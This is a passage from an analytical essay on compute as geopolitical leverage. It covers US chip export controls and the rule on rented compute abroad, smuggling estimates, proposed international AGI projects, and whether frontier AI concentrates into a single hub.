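| 1.5 | 16 | 51 | 400 |
| 1.78 | 5.9 | 12 | 47 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.7 | 4.5 |
| 6.38 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| 8.07 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.5 |

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of s for AI chips, so the last two rows use published figures for all computers, electronics and optical equipment, including laptops and cameras. A company can replace one brand of laptop with another far more easily than it can replace Nvidia's chips with Huawei's, so these figures are probably too high for AI chips.

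*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates a different elasticity: how well researchers can replace computing power in AI research. The estimate is 2.58 with one method and about zero with another that accounts for the scale of frontier experiments. Both use only 27 observations. They are relevant to how much a lack of chips would harm a lab's research, but not to how easily the lab could find other chips.

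The estimated loss depends heavily on s, which is uncertain. Suppose AI chips make up 1% of a country's input costs, and the country makes none itself and loses 86% of its supply. The same calculation as for finance shows profits falling by about 1.5% if s is 6.38, and by about 15% if s is 1.5.

Frontier labs move work among Nvidia, Google and Amazon chips, which suggests a fairly high elasticity of substitution. But the United States could withhold all three, so its leverage depends on how well foreign chips can replace American ones. Huawei's chips are reasonable substitutes for running models but poorer ones for training them, so the elasticity is probably lower for a lab than for a company that only uses finished models.

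The formula also assumes that the remaining suppliers can sell more without raising their prices. Huawei could perhaps supply a few thousand chips to a small country, but it couldn't replace Nvidia for a large one, because it doesn't make enough chips even for Chinese companies. So even if the elasticity is high, the formula would understate the damage to a large country in the first few years.

### Rented chips and owned chips

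A cut-off takes effect much faster if a country rents its computing power than if it owns the chips. A cloud company can close an account within minutes, and the customer's programs stop running. If a chip seller cuts off a company that owns its chips and keeps them in its own data centre, the company loses replacements, repairs and software updates, but the chips it already has keep working as before.

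Suppose a country's AI compute is worth 100 a year and finding another source would take three years. If it rents all its compute and is cut off, it loses 300. If it owns its chips, and a fifth of the original stock wears out each year, it loses about 10 in the first year, 30 in the second and 50 in the third, or 90 in all. The chips work like a stockpile and give the country time to find another supplier.

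Owning chips protects a hospital that runs the same model every day better than it protects a frontier lab. A lab that planned to double its compute every year would plan to have eight times as much after three years. If it could buy no more chips, it would have only 40% of its original stock by then, or 5% of what it had planned.

Renting also exposes customers to surveillance, since the cloud company knows who they are and how much compute they use. Farrell and Newman's panopticon effect therefore applies much more to rented compute than to chips that customers keep in their own buildings. A customer can reduce the danger of a cut-off by using two cloud companies, but this helps little if both are American and the US government orders both to stop serving it.

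A government that wanted lasting leverage would thus prefer its companies to rent out chips instead of selling them. Other governments have the opposite interest and may pay extra to own chips on their own territory. A data centre's location matters as well as its ownership. If an American company runs one abroad, the US government can order the company to shut out local users, but the host government can seize the building and the chips.

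Sellers could in principle build chips that they can switch off remotely. Owners of such chips would be almost as exposed to a cutoff as renters. If buyers knew this, they would have more reason to support a rival, by the reasoning of Clayton and colleagues.

### An Intelsat for AI

Under several proposals, the leading AI country would share control in return for other countries' cooperation. MacAskill and Hadshar suggest that an international project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) could copy the early Intelsat, in which the United States had most of the votes but needed some allied support for important decisions. They define AGI as AI that matches the most capable people at essentially all economically relevant mental work. The United States would gain allied talent, money and legitimacy, and its allies would gain access to the technology and a say in how the project used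 it.

MacAskill and Hadshar recommend starting with a few close allies and an interim agreement, because this let governments set up Intelsat within two years. But Europe accepted the interim agreement partly because everyone expected America's technological lead to shrink, which would strengthen Europe's position when they renegotiated. America's lead in AGI might grow instead. MacAskill and Hadshar acknowledge that the United States would then be less willing to give up influence later, so a promise to renegotiate would be worth less to its allies.

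MacAskill and Hadshar also note that AGI has greater military importance than communications satellites, which would make the United States more reluctant to share it. But the country's dependence on allies for chipmaking could make an agreement more attractive to both sides, though it might also slow the negotiations. They claim only that Intelsat would be a promising model if governments centralised AGI development, not that governments should do so.

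MacAskill later drafted a treaty in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which he describes as closer to work in progress. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Taiwan would not be a founder, to make it easier for China to take part, but could join later. The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to decide ordinary questions alone. Major decisions, such as what values to give the AI and when to release it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, so the United States would need at least five of the other eight founders to agree.

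Members would stop training frontier models for AI research outside the project. Non-members that agreed not to train such models would get cheap, restricted access to the project's AI, a share of its equity and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Non-members that refused would lose all AI-related trade. In terms of the participation constraint, the plan makes compliance more attractive and refusal more painful. It limits what the United States can do to its partners but gives the partnership great leverage over other countries.

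Forethought also proposes ways to make the American promise credible. Half of the data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that could shut the data centres down. If technically feasible, the project would encrypt its models and split them among the founders, two-thirds of whom would have to agree before anyone could decrypt them.

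These safeguards would be stronger than votes alone, because a government can ignore a vote. But ordinary computers have to decrypt a model to run it, so whoever controls the building might be able to copy the model. A shutdown switch also creates a new chokepoint. If one founder could use it alone, that founder could threaten all the others. If several had to agree, the United States might seize the data centres before they reached agreement.

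MacAskill favours such a project only tentatively. He worries that it would be bureaucratic and make poor decisions, and that a monopoly on AGI would concentrate too much power. More participants could also make it harder to keep the models secure, and China might respond by racing to build its own.

### Open global investment

Under open global investment, one or more companies would develop AGI, and people, funds and governments around the world could buy shares in them. The host government would regulate the companies but promise not to nationalise them, tax them punitively or force foreigners to sell their shares. The companies could also put data centres in many countries, which would give other governments something to seize if the host broke these promises.

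This is much closer to how the industry already works. Anyone can buy shares in Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, so part of the plan needs no treaty. It also relies on property law, which courts and investors know well, rather than on untested international institutions. Foreign governments that expected to share the profits might have less reason to build rival systems. Votes would go to whoever could afford shares, so poor countries would have little influence, though they would have none in a purely American project.

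However, dividends don't replace access to AI. If the United States banned exports of the best models, foreign shareholders would still receive dividends, but their countries' hospitals, companies and armies could not use those models. For this reason, China would probably continue its own AI programme however many shares it held. The United States could also freeze a foreign government's shares, as it froze the American assets of the Russian bank VTB in 2022. A country that had invested heavily would then risk losing both its stake and its access if it refused a demand, which would give Washington more leverage over it.

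## US chip export controls as a test of leverage

A hub's controller has leverage over a user only if the user can keep or regain access by giving something up. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that handles export controls, began to require licences for sales of advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China. Its stated aim was to limit China's ability to build advanced weapons and plan military operations, and it named no concession that would end the restrictions. At first, the controls tested how much compute the United States could deny to China. They became a test of leverage once Washington began to bargain over the restrictions and to set terms for other countries that wanted American chips.

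### Four years of changing rules

Mondaq's *BIS Imposes New Controls Targeting China's Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Industries* (2022) predicted that the controls' long-term effect would depend on whether the EU, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan adopted similar ones. Washington also claimed authority over much of what their companies made. Under its foreign direct product rules, a product made abroad can need an American licence if its makers used certain American technology or equipment. TSMC's factories use American machines, so the rules cover nearly all the best AI chips. BIS has enforced such rules against foreign companies. In June 2026, Germany's Bosch agreed to pay $36 million for selling Huawei about $72 million worth of foreign-made sensors and car software without a licence, according to BIS's *News and Updates* (2026).

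The first controls set performance limits, and Nvidia designed slower chips for China that stayed within them. In October 2023 BIS changed the limits to cover more chips. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips* explains that BIS also began to require a licence for selling controlled chips to any company headquartered in China or certain other countries, wherever the chips were going.

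In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued a rule that sorted countries into tiers and required licences to export advanced chips anywhere in the world, with exceptions for trusted buyers (Perkins Coie, *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, 2025). The Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce the rule.

US policy towards China changed several times. In April 2025 the government began requiring a licence for the H20, a chip Nvidia designed to comply with the earlier limits, and in July it allowed sales again. On 8 December President Trump said that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a much more powerful chip, and that the US government would take 25% of the revenue. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into practice by promising to judge each application separately.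 An independent laboratory in the United States has to test the chips, and shipments to China can't exceed half the volume sold to American customers. Between December 2025 and May 2026, Washington issued licences for about 879,000 chips.

At the end of May BIS tightened its policy again, confirming in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that Chinese companies needed licences even for chips they installed outside China. The decision not to enforce the worldwide rule had made such sales possible, according to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*, and it was unclear how many chips had been sold this way in a year. These reversals gave Chinese buyers a reason to look for other suppliers even while they could still buy from Nvidia.

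### The rule of November 2026

Chinese companies that could not buy Nvidia's best chips could usually rent them. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand joined the top importers of AI chips as data centres there began selling computing time to China. On 19 November 2026, BIS published a rule to restrict this trade.

A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million units of aggregate total processing performance (TPP) to companies headquartered in China, Macau or 21 other countries, including Russia and Iran. A chip's TPP is the number of trillions of operations it can do per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. An Nvidia H100 can do about 1,979 trillion operations per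 second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800. Aggregate TPP is the sum for all the chips involved.

The limit is therefore about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), or about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips. DeepSeek said training its V3 model in 2024 took about 2.8 million chip-hours on a version of the H100 made for China, which would take about five months with 750 such chips. Within the limit, a company could serve many customers or train a small model but could not keep up with frontier labs that use tens of thousands of chips.

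Data centres that pool their computing power count as one site. The rule also covers indirect customers. If a company from an unlisted country rents chips to train a model for a Chinese company, the supplier may still need a licence, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes the other main provisions. Suppliers need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where Washington sees a higher risk that smugglers will divert them. Companies headquartered in the United States can still receive chips there without a licence if BIS receives the required monthly reports. Data centres that already served Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days from 19 November (until 17 February 2027) to get a licence. The rule exempts computing used only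 for commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos an app shows its users, as long as someone files a report. Much of ByteDance's and Alibaba's ordinary business can therefore continue.

Chip factories and packaging companies also face tighter controls on advanced chips made for designers that BIS has neither approved nor authorised. Companies headquartered in Israel, for example, need individual approval. These controls affect Chinese companies that design their own AI chips and want a foreign factory to make them.

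Washington's legal authority over rented computing is less certain than its authority over chip exports. BIS previously advised that selling computing capacity was not subject to export rules, because the provider ships nothing to the user. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS also urged Congress to pass a law on remote access, apparently because it thought it needed one. The House passed such a bill in January 2026. BIS now says its 2023 rule already covered some rentals, including data centres where a Chinese company used more than half the computing power. Companies that thought they were renting legally could therefore face penalties for past business. If a court rejected BIS's interpretation, Washington could still decide who may buy chips but would have less control over how buyers used them.

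### How much compute was rented or smuggled?

Chinese companies rented between 24% and about 30% of their compute abroad, according to different estimates. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated in October 2026 that the share could reach roughly one-third by the end of 2027, according to CNA's *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*. Chips rented abroad never enter China, so they don't appear in Chinese import records. Researchers have to work out how many chips foreign data centres hold and who uses them, but operators rarely publish their customer lists.

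If Chinese companies lost 30% of their compute, they would need to add 43% to what remained from other sources to make up the difference. If they lost 24%, they would need to add 32%. These percentages of lost compute also understate the effect on new models, because Alibaba and ByteDance trained their latest models on rented chips, as IBTimes UK's *Alibaba and ByteDance Move AI Training To Southeast Asia* (2025) reports.

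Smuggling is even harder to measure. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought computing power equal to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The figure comes from estimating the flow at both its source and its destination.

Epoch AI estimated how many chips were smuggled into China by first collecting allegations of chips leaving legal supply chains. The cases it found in indictments and news investigations covered almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. It lowered this figure because some allegations might be false and some chips might not have reached China, then raised it to account for undiscovered smuggling. This last adjustment matters most. For example, 100,000 discovered chips would imply a total of 400,000 if investigators find a quarter of smuggled chips, but 125,000 if they find 80%. Epoch AI's central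 guess is that they find about a quarter, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

The other estimate starts with sellers inside China, where reselling the chips is legal. Epoch AI multiplied the likely number of sellers by the likely number of chips each one sold. For 2024, its ranges were 38 to 150 sellers and 204 to 12,000 chips per seller. At the geometric midpoints of those ranges, 75 sellers would have sold about 1,560 chips each, or 117,000 in total. Epoch AI also thinks that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through such sellers, which would bring the total to about 143,000. Its full simulation, which allows for a few very large sellers, gave a higher total of 169,000.

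For both years together, the supply-chain method gave a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents, and the seller method gave 700,000. ChinaTalk had earlier estimated 452,000. The agreement between these estimates is weaker evidence than it seems, because several cases appear in both of Epoch AI's databases, and both ChinaTalk and Epoch AI built on the same earlier work by CNAS. But the lower end of the range seems fairly reliable, since the total from public allegations alone nearly reaches it.

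Epoch AI's figures imply that China had obtained about 1.2 million H100-equivalents through legal imports and its own production. Smuggled chips would then make up about 35% of the compute in China, with a range of 19% to 57%. This total excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. If they rented 24–30% of their compute and smugglers supplied a third of the rest, renting and smuggling together would account for about half of their compute. This is a rough estimate because the underlying figures don't all refer to the same date.

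Fines alone may not deter smuggling. In February 2026 the toolmaker Applied Materials paid $252 million, twice the value of the equipment it had illegally shipped to China and the most the law allows. Epoch AI notes that smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times their original price. A smuggler who makes $50 on $100 worth of chips and risks a $200 fine can expect a profit unless the chance of being caught is above 25%, which is about Epoch AI's central guess for that chance. Smugglers also risk prison and lost business, and American prosecutors disrupted several large operations in 2025 and 2026.

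### What changed in Chinese models

The controls have not stopped Chinese developers from making models only about six months behind the best American ones. DeepSeek had stockpiled many Nvidia chips before the bans and trained its model in China, while some other companies rented chips abroad. Chinese companies also legally imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s, equivalent to about 220,000 H100s, before the April 2025 restriction. Because the controls had such large gaps, we can't infer from the record up to 2026 how Chinese developers would have performed under complete controls or none.

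Chinese developers would keep the efficient methods they learned during the chip shortage even if the controls ended, but they still have less compute to use with them. Suppose a company's compute doubles every year. Suddenly losing 30% would set it back about six months, and it would stay six months behind its original path if it then grew at the old rate. The delay could shrink if the company improves its methods, or grow if it has lost the chips it needed most for training.

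The November rule should provide better evidence, because it closes one of the largest gaps. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors that the rule "sets everyone back in China" and would probably delay the company's next models. *Tencent, Alibaba, ByteDance shift AI chip spending to Chinese alternatives*, in the Hindustan Times, reports that the developer Z.AI has fallen behind schedule on its next flagship model. Another developer, Moonshot AI, warned that losing its overseas compute could extend the time between major models from six months to more than a year.

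If training time is inversely proportional to compute, Moonshot's warning implies that it would lose at least half of its compute. That is plausible for a young company that rents most of its chips. Companies may exaggerate the harm to win sympathy or explain other delays, although Lau had little reason to alarm Tencent's own investors. These are early reports, and the deadline for existing data-centre customers is not until February.

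The controls should hinder the training of new Chinese models more than the use of existing ones. Huawei's chips are better at running models than at training them, and anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can keep using it.

### What other countries gave in return

Washington has gained clearer concessions from countries that it still allows to buy chips. In July 2026 BIS allowed the government of the United Arab Emirates and certain companies there to receive advanced AI chips without a licence. The UAE reaffirmed its commitment to match its own data-centre investments with investments in the United States, and BIS also cited the UAE's military cooperation. This fits the definition of leverage better than the ban on China does, because the UAE got access in return for things Washington wanted. Some of the American investments may be profitable for the UAE, in which case they are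 a small concession. The November rule requires a licence for other chip shipments to the UAE, so approved buyers would lose their licence-free access if BIS withdrew its approval.

In the same rule, Washington warned that if governments tolerated evasion, it could restrict their exports to the United States or blacklist companies. A few days before the rule came out, Malaysia's trade minister said that data centres there would have to disclose their imports of graphics processors and their power use. That decision can't have been a response to the rule, though it may reflect earlier American pressure.

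The exemption for companies headquartered in the United States could strengthen US leverage. An American cloud company can get chips for a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor needs one. If American companies end up with more of the region's compute, local users will rent more of what they use instead of owning it, so a future cut-off would take effect faster. Southeast Asian governments have the opposite interest, since their countries lose both local ownership and Chinese customers.

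### Checks on customers

Export controls also give Washington information. To avoid supplying a restricted data centre, a chip seller has to find out whether the data centre's customers have direct or indirect Chinese owners. It must also keep records of the data centre's checks. If the data centre won't provide enough information, the seller has to assume that the sale needs a licence. A data centre in Thailand can therefore lose its chip supply because it won't disclose its customers, even if none of them is Chinese.

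BIS receives some information directly. Each monthly report on chips going to American companies in Southeast Asia or Brazil must list the buyer, its parent company, the destination, any other users, the exact product and its total processing performance, the quantity, and the date. BIS says applicants for licences to sell H200s to China must also list remote users from eight places, including China, Russia and Iran.

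This gives Washington a version of the panopticon effect. The information can also make a cut-off more precise. If BIS learns that a data centre has ten customers and one works for a Chinese company, it can threaten to cut off the data centre's chip supply unless the data centre drops that customer. Without the records, BIS would have to restrict the whole data centre or do nothing.

Customer records show who is paying for compute and how much they use, but not what they do with it. A large customer might be training a frontier model or serving millions of users. Cloud companies could often tell the difference by looking at how the chips communicate, but the rule mainly covers ownership and end use. Customers can also hide their owners, so the records may miss those trying hardest to avoid detection. Honest customers still have to disclose business information to a supplier and perhaps to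 a foreign government, which gives them a reason to prefer chips without American conditions.

### Nvidia's interests and Washington's

When the US government blocks a sale to China, Nvidia loses the revenue and may lose a customer for future chips. In November 2025 the company complained that the rules left the Chinese market to "rapidly growing foreign competitors", according to Asia Financial's *Nvidia’s Biggest Chinese Buyer Can No Longer Use Its Chips For AI*. Nvidia had already designed chips to fit American limits, which let it keep selling but gave China more compute than a complete ban would have.

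While chips are scarce, Nvidia can sell many of the chips meant for China to other buyers, so losing a Chinese order costs it less than the order's full price. Its bigger worry is that Chinese programmers would learn to write code for Huawei's chips, which would strengthen a rival's software even after the shortage ended. A government that cares mainly about military competition over the next few years may accept that risk, while a company that expects to sell chips for decades has more reason to resist.

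US officials have not agreed on which approach is better. When BIS allowed H200 sales, its head, Jeffrey Kessler, said that controlled sales would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem", which is close to Nvidia's argument. The Treasury and the National Security Council then directed BIS to issue the November rule. WilmerHale sees this unusual arrangement as a sign that agencies disagree. The 25% charge on H200 sales also gives the government a financial interest in allowing them.

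Allowing chip sales to China keeps Chinese companies dependent, so Washington can threaten to cut them off. But the chips also help China while it complies, and they would keep working for years after a cut-off. A ban denies China that benefit, but once it is imposed, Washington can no longer threaten it. Washington has tried to keep its leverage while limiting the benefit to China, by allowing sales of older chips and withholding newer ones. This works only if Chinese companies value the older chips enough to keep buying them but can't use them to catch up.

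In November 2026 Nvidia said it was "no longer shipping" H200s to China, although Washington had approved some sales. Jensen Huang, the industry's most prominent opponent of chip controls, had just resigned as Nvidia's chief executive. Nvidia's new caution shows that its split with the government can narrow. A company facing close scrutiny may give up legal sales because a mistake could cost it more than the orders are worth.

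### Rare earths and the 2025 truce

China refines about nine-tenths of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in the strong magnets inside car motors, aircraft and weapons. In April 2025, after Trump announced high tariffs, China began requiring export licences for seven of them and for magnets that contain them. Carmakers soon ran short, and Ford closed a factory in Chicago for a week.

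This threat took effect much faster than the American chip controls. A carmaker needs new magnets for every car, and many held only a few weeks' supply, but an AI company that can't buy more chips can keep using the ones it owns. China could therefore cause serious disruption by withholding materials worth far less than the chips it wanted from the United States.

In September 2025 BIS extended its blacklist to any company at least half owned by companies already on it. Ten days later China announced much wider controls on rare earths. Foreign companies would need China's permission to export some products if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of their value, and China would review uses in advanced chips case by case. The measure copied the reach of the American foreign direct product rules by claiming authority over goods made and sold outside China.

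Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff, but he and President Xi Jinping agreed to a truce at the end of October. China suspended the new controls for a year, though it kept the licensing system it had introduced in April. The United States suspended its rule on subsidiaries from 10 November 2025 until 9 November 2026, as BIS (2025) announced.

China won a real concession, because the suspended rule would have restricted many subsidiaries at once. But it had to give up its own new controls in return, and the American controls on advanced chips stayed in place. Washington approved H200 sales five weeks later. The approval may have been part of the same improvement in relations, although BIS presented it as a way to help American technology companies.

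China's leverage did not prevent the November 2026 rule, a major new restriction. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures the day after BIS released it, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*. The trade truce was due to expire in January 2027, so both governments could still use their controls in negotiations. Trump was promoting deals with India, Australia and Japan to reduce their dependence on any single supplier of critical minerals, as The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* reports. New mines and refineries will take years to build, but they would weaken China's threat just as a Chinese chip industry would weaken America's.

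### Do the controls help Chinese chipmakers?

Critics argue that the controls give Chinese chipmakers customers they could not have won on quality. AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (December 2026) reported that all three companies were moving part of their 2027 spending to Chinese suppliers. Tencent had planned to spend at least $4.2 billion on Nvidia chips and was considering moving up to half of its budget for those chips and related hardware. Alibaba plans to spend more on its own chip division, and ByteDance on its own designs. With guaranteed buyers, chipmakers can raise money for new designs, and their customers will write the software that makes the next chips easier to use.

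Defenders of the controls reply that China was trying to replace foreign chips anyway. Its government adopted a plan in 2014 to lead the world in semiconductors by 2030, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*. In August 2025, a month after Washington allowed H20 sales again, Chinese regulators told companies to stop ordering Nvidia's AI chips. They also required new data centres with state funding to use Chinese chips. Chinese companies still wanted Nvidia's products, but their government was willing to accept worse chips for a while to build up its own industry. Clayton and colleagues' model predicts this behaviour from a government that fears future coercion, and Washington can't keep such a country dependent simply by offering to sell.

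The controls probably changed Chinese companies' plans more than Beijing's. They gave Tencent and Alibaba a commercial reason to support a policy that Beijing already wanted, much as the American refusal to launch Symphonie helped France persuade its partners to pay for Ariane.

Chinese chipmakers can't immediately increase output to meet new demand, however. Epoch AI assumes a price of $20,000 for Huawei's Ascend 950DT, so half of Tencent's $4.2 billion would buy 105,000. That is about a third of what Huawei is expected to make in 2026, and DeepSeek alone plans to use at least 160,000. Output should be higher in 2027, when Tencent would spend the money, but Chinese chipmakers remain short of memory and factory capacity. American controls on chipmaking tools limit both. TSMC has also suspended some orders for advanced chips from Chinese designers and directed them towards much older production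 methods.

The extra demand should therefore help Chinese chipmakers less while they can already sell everything they make. It will matter more if they get enough tools and memory to expand, because the controls will have given them customers and experienced programmers. Washington can delay that expansion by restricting tools as well as chips, but only if the Netherlands, Japan and other suppliers cooperate. In early December, Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance were still waiting to see how strictly Washington would enforce the new rule before deciding how much of their spending to move.

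## Does frontier AI tend towards a single hub? The argument tested premise by premise

Washington will have more leverage over China and everyone else if frontier AI settles into a single hub than if it splits into several. The argument for a single hub has four premises: compute is already concentrated, compute determines who has the best models, whoever is ahead pulls further ahead, and rivals can neither copy the leader nor do without it. If all four are true, a modest advantage today could grow until everyone else depends on one supplier.

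Marty and Warin (2025), in *Territorial Control of Data and Compute in Generative AI*, defend a milder version. They argue that data and compute matter more than talent or algorithms in determining who can train leading models, and that a few firms and regions will keep control of both unless governments intervene. But a few firms can still compete, even within one country.

### Is compute already concentrated?

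AI compute is concentrated by country. Epoch AI estimates from customs records that the American share of AI compute sold since 2022 is 72% and the Chinese share is about 10%. Those two shares alone give a Herfindahl–Hirschman index of 0.53.

Ownership is more spread out. By Epoch AI's count, the five hyperscalers own 71% of the world's AI compute. Google has about a quarter of the world total and Meta about a tenth. If Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle held equal parts of the rest of that 71%, the five companies' shares would give a concentration index of about 0.12.

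The owner of a chip is often not its user. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts rented chips as belonging to the cloud company, so OpenAI and Anthropic hardly appear in the ownership figures. The table shows Epoch AI's estimates of how much compute the five largest labs used in December 2025 for research, training and serving customers.

| Lab | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
| --- | --- | --- |
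| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

No lab dominates, and the index for these five alone is 0.22, barely above the 0.20 that five equal labs would give. DeepMind may have had more compute than OpenAI. The estimate for DeepMind has a wide range because outsiders don't know how Google divides its chips among DeepMind, cloud customers and products such as search. Together the five labs used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or 38% of the roughly 16 million then in operation.

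Competitors also rent from one another. Google supplies OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, rents capacity to Google and Anthropic. This gives Google some power over its rivals, but Google would lose a lot of money by using that power. The forecasting company FutureSearch (2026) estimates a 59% chance that Anthropic's spending at Google Cloud will pass Google's revenue from Gemini before 2028, which would give Google a good reason to keep supplying Anthropic.

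Concentration among the labs could still rise quickly. Together, OpenAI and Anthropic used 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI considers a scenario in which they keep growing faster than everyone else. If their compute quadruples every year while the world's triples, their share grows by a third each year. Starting from 20%, it would reach 41% after two and a half years and 84% after five.

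That pace gets harder to sustain as the two labs' share rises, because once they use most of the world's chips, their compute can't grow faster than chip production. Epoch AI calculates that they could then keep quadrupling their compute only if the industry more than doubled its spending every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. It also finds that the computing power of new chips has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, well short of fourfold. Even if the labs kept up the pace, this extreme projection would end with two companies rather than one.

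The first premise is therefore true of the United States but not of any single lab. A customer who falls out with OpenAI has other suppliers with similar resources, but those alternatives offer little protection to a foreign government that fears an American cut-off, because all five labs are American.

### Does compute decide who leads?

Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, told TIME that compute is "arguably the single biggest driver of AI progress". Researchers usually find that a model's prediction error shrinks by a roughly constant proportion with each tenfold increase in training compute. If that proportion were 10%, a lab with three times its rival's compute would have an error about 5% smaller, and each further 10% cut would take ten times as much compute as the last. Marty and Warin are more optimistic about the returns. A small difference in error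 can also matter a great deal on a long task, where one mistake may ruin the result.

The labs' record in 2026 fits a loose version of the second premise better than a strict one. Google owned more AI compute than any other company, yet it went more than seven months without releasing a proprietary model above its smaller Flash class. Xataka's *Gemini 4 ha dado un salto enorme en calidad* reports that in August the research firm SemiAnalysis wrote off Gemini and stopped counting DeepMind as a frontier lab.

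Google then recovered within weeks. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that Argon tied OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with a score of 53 on the firm's Intelligence Index, a collection of tests of AI models. Google's previous large model had scored 30. In mid-October FutureSearch still didn't expect a Gemini model to top the index until about November 2027. Within weeks Gemini 4 Carbon led a new, stricter version of the index, according to Hospodářské noviny's *Google má opět nejlepší AI na světě*.

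Google's slump shows that a lab can have as much compute as anyone and still fall behind. Its recovery supports the premise more, since a lab without the chips could hardly have caught up so fast. Anthropic had about 70% of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025, and in July 2026 its Claude Fable 5 was one of the two highest-ranked models. Meta had nearly as much compute as Anthropic but was still trying to catch up in May. A lab seems to need a great deal of compute to stay at the front, but among labs with enough of it, the order seems to depend on other things.

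Better methods also let a lab get the same result from less compute. Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, gives an estimate that this efficiency doubles every 8 months, with a range of 5 to 14 months. At the 8-month rate, a lab with a third of its rival's compute needs about 13 months to match what the rival can do today. But if the rival learns the same methods, it still has a threefold lead after those 13 months. A follower catches up only if it finds methods the leader doesn't have, or if customers stop caring about the difference.

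The general fall in training costs explains much of the cost gap between GPT-4 and DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025. Taboga reports that training R1 and its base model cost about $5.9 million, excluding earlier research, compared with an estimated $79 million for GPT-4 and $170 million for Meta's Llama 3.1. GPT-4 was 22 months older, and over that time better methods at the central rate and cheaper chips would have cut the cost of matching it about elevenfold. R1 cost thirteen times less and was a better model, so DeepSeek beat the trend, but by less than the raw figures suggest. It beat the trend by much more against Llama 3.1, which was only six months older and cost 29 times as much, although later analyses questioned DeepSeek's claims.

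In May 2025, Google co-founder Sergey Brin said he expected algorithms to matter more than compute, probably, as they had in older problems such as simulating how stars and planets pull on one another (Kantrowitz, 2025, *Demis Hassabis and Sergey Brin on AI Scaling, AGI Timeline, Robotics*). Demis Hassabis, who then ran DeepMind, said a lab needs both. Algorithms and compute are hard to separate because researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which use much of a lab's compute.

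The gap between the United States and China is another check. The United States has about seven times as much AI compute as China, which should put China about 23 months behind at the central rate of algorithmic progress. Even at the fastest rate in the range, the lag should be 14 months, but Chinese models have recently been about six months behind. Part of the difference is because Chinese companies also rent chips abroad, and American companies use many of their chips for work other than training frontier models. Copying probably explains some of the rest.

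### Does a lead feed itself?

A lead in AI can reinforce itself because a better model brings in more revenue, which the company can spend on compute to help produce an even better one. Anthropic's annualised revenue was approaching $45 billion by May 2026, according to Epoch AI, and its compute spending was due to double in a single quarter, from about $3 billion to $6 billion.

However, this loop helped Anthropic, a challenger, catch up with OpenAI. Labs that have fallen behind can also get money elsewhere. Alphabet, Google's parent company, planned to spend about $205 billion in 2026, largely on AI infrastructure, and could draw on its advertising business while Gemini was out of favour. But its shareholders won't accept unlimited spending. Xataka reports that fear of this plan reduced Alphabet's value by half a trillion dollars in one day in October.

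Jasjeet Sekhon, DeepMind's chief strategy officer, has admitted that AI revenue does not yet sustain the industry's spending, according to The Next Web. Sekhon says the case for investing rests increasingly on AI that improves itself. If so, a lab's budget depends on investors' expectations as well as its current sales. Customers also don't always stay with the leader. According to Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026), Koray Kavukcuoglu, who took over from Hassabis in August, said people were ready to change platforms when they saw something that worked better.

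The other loop has no close counterpart in older infrastructure. A busy telegraph cable earned money for the next one, but it didn't help engineers invent a better cable. An AI model can write code, suggest experiments and check results for the team building its successor. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement, or RSI.

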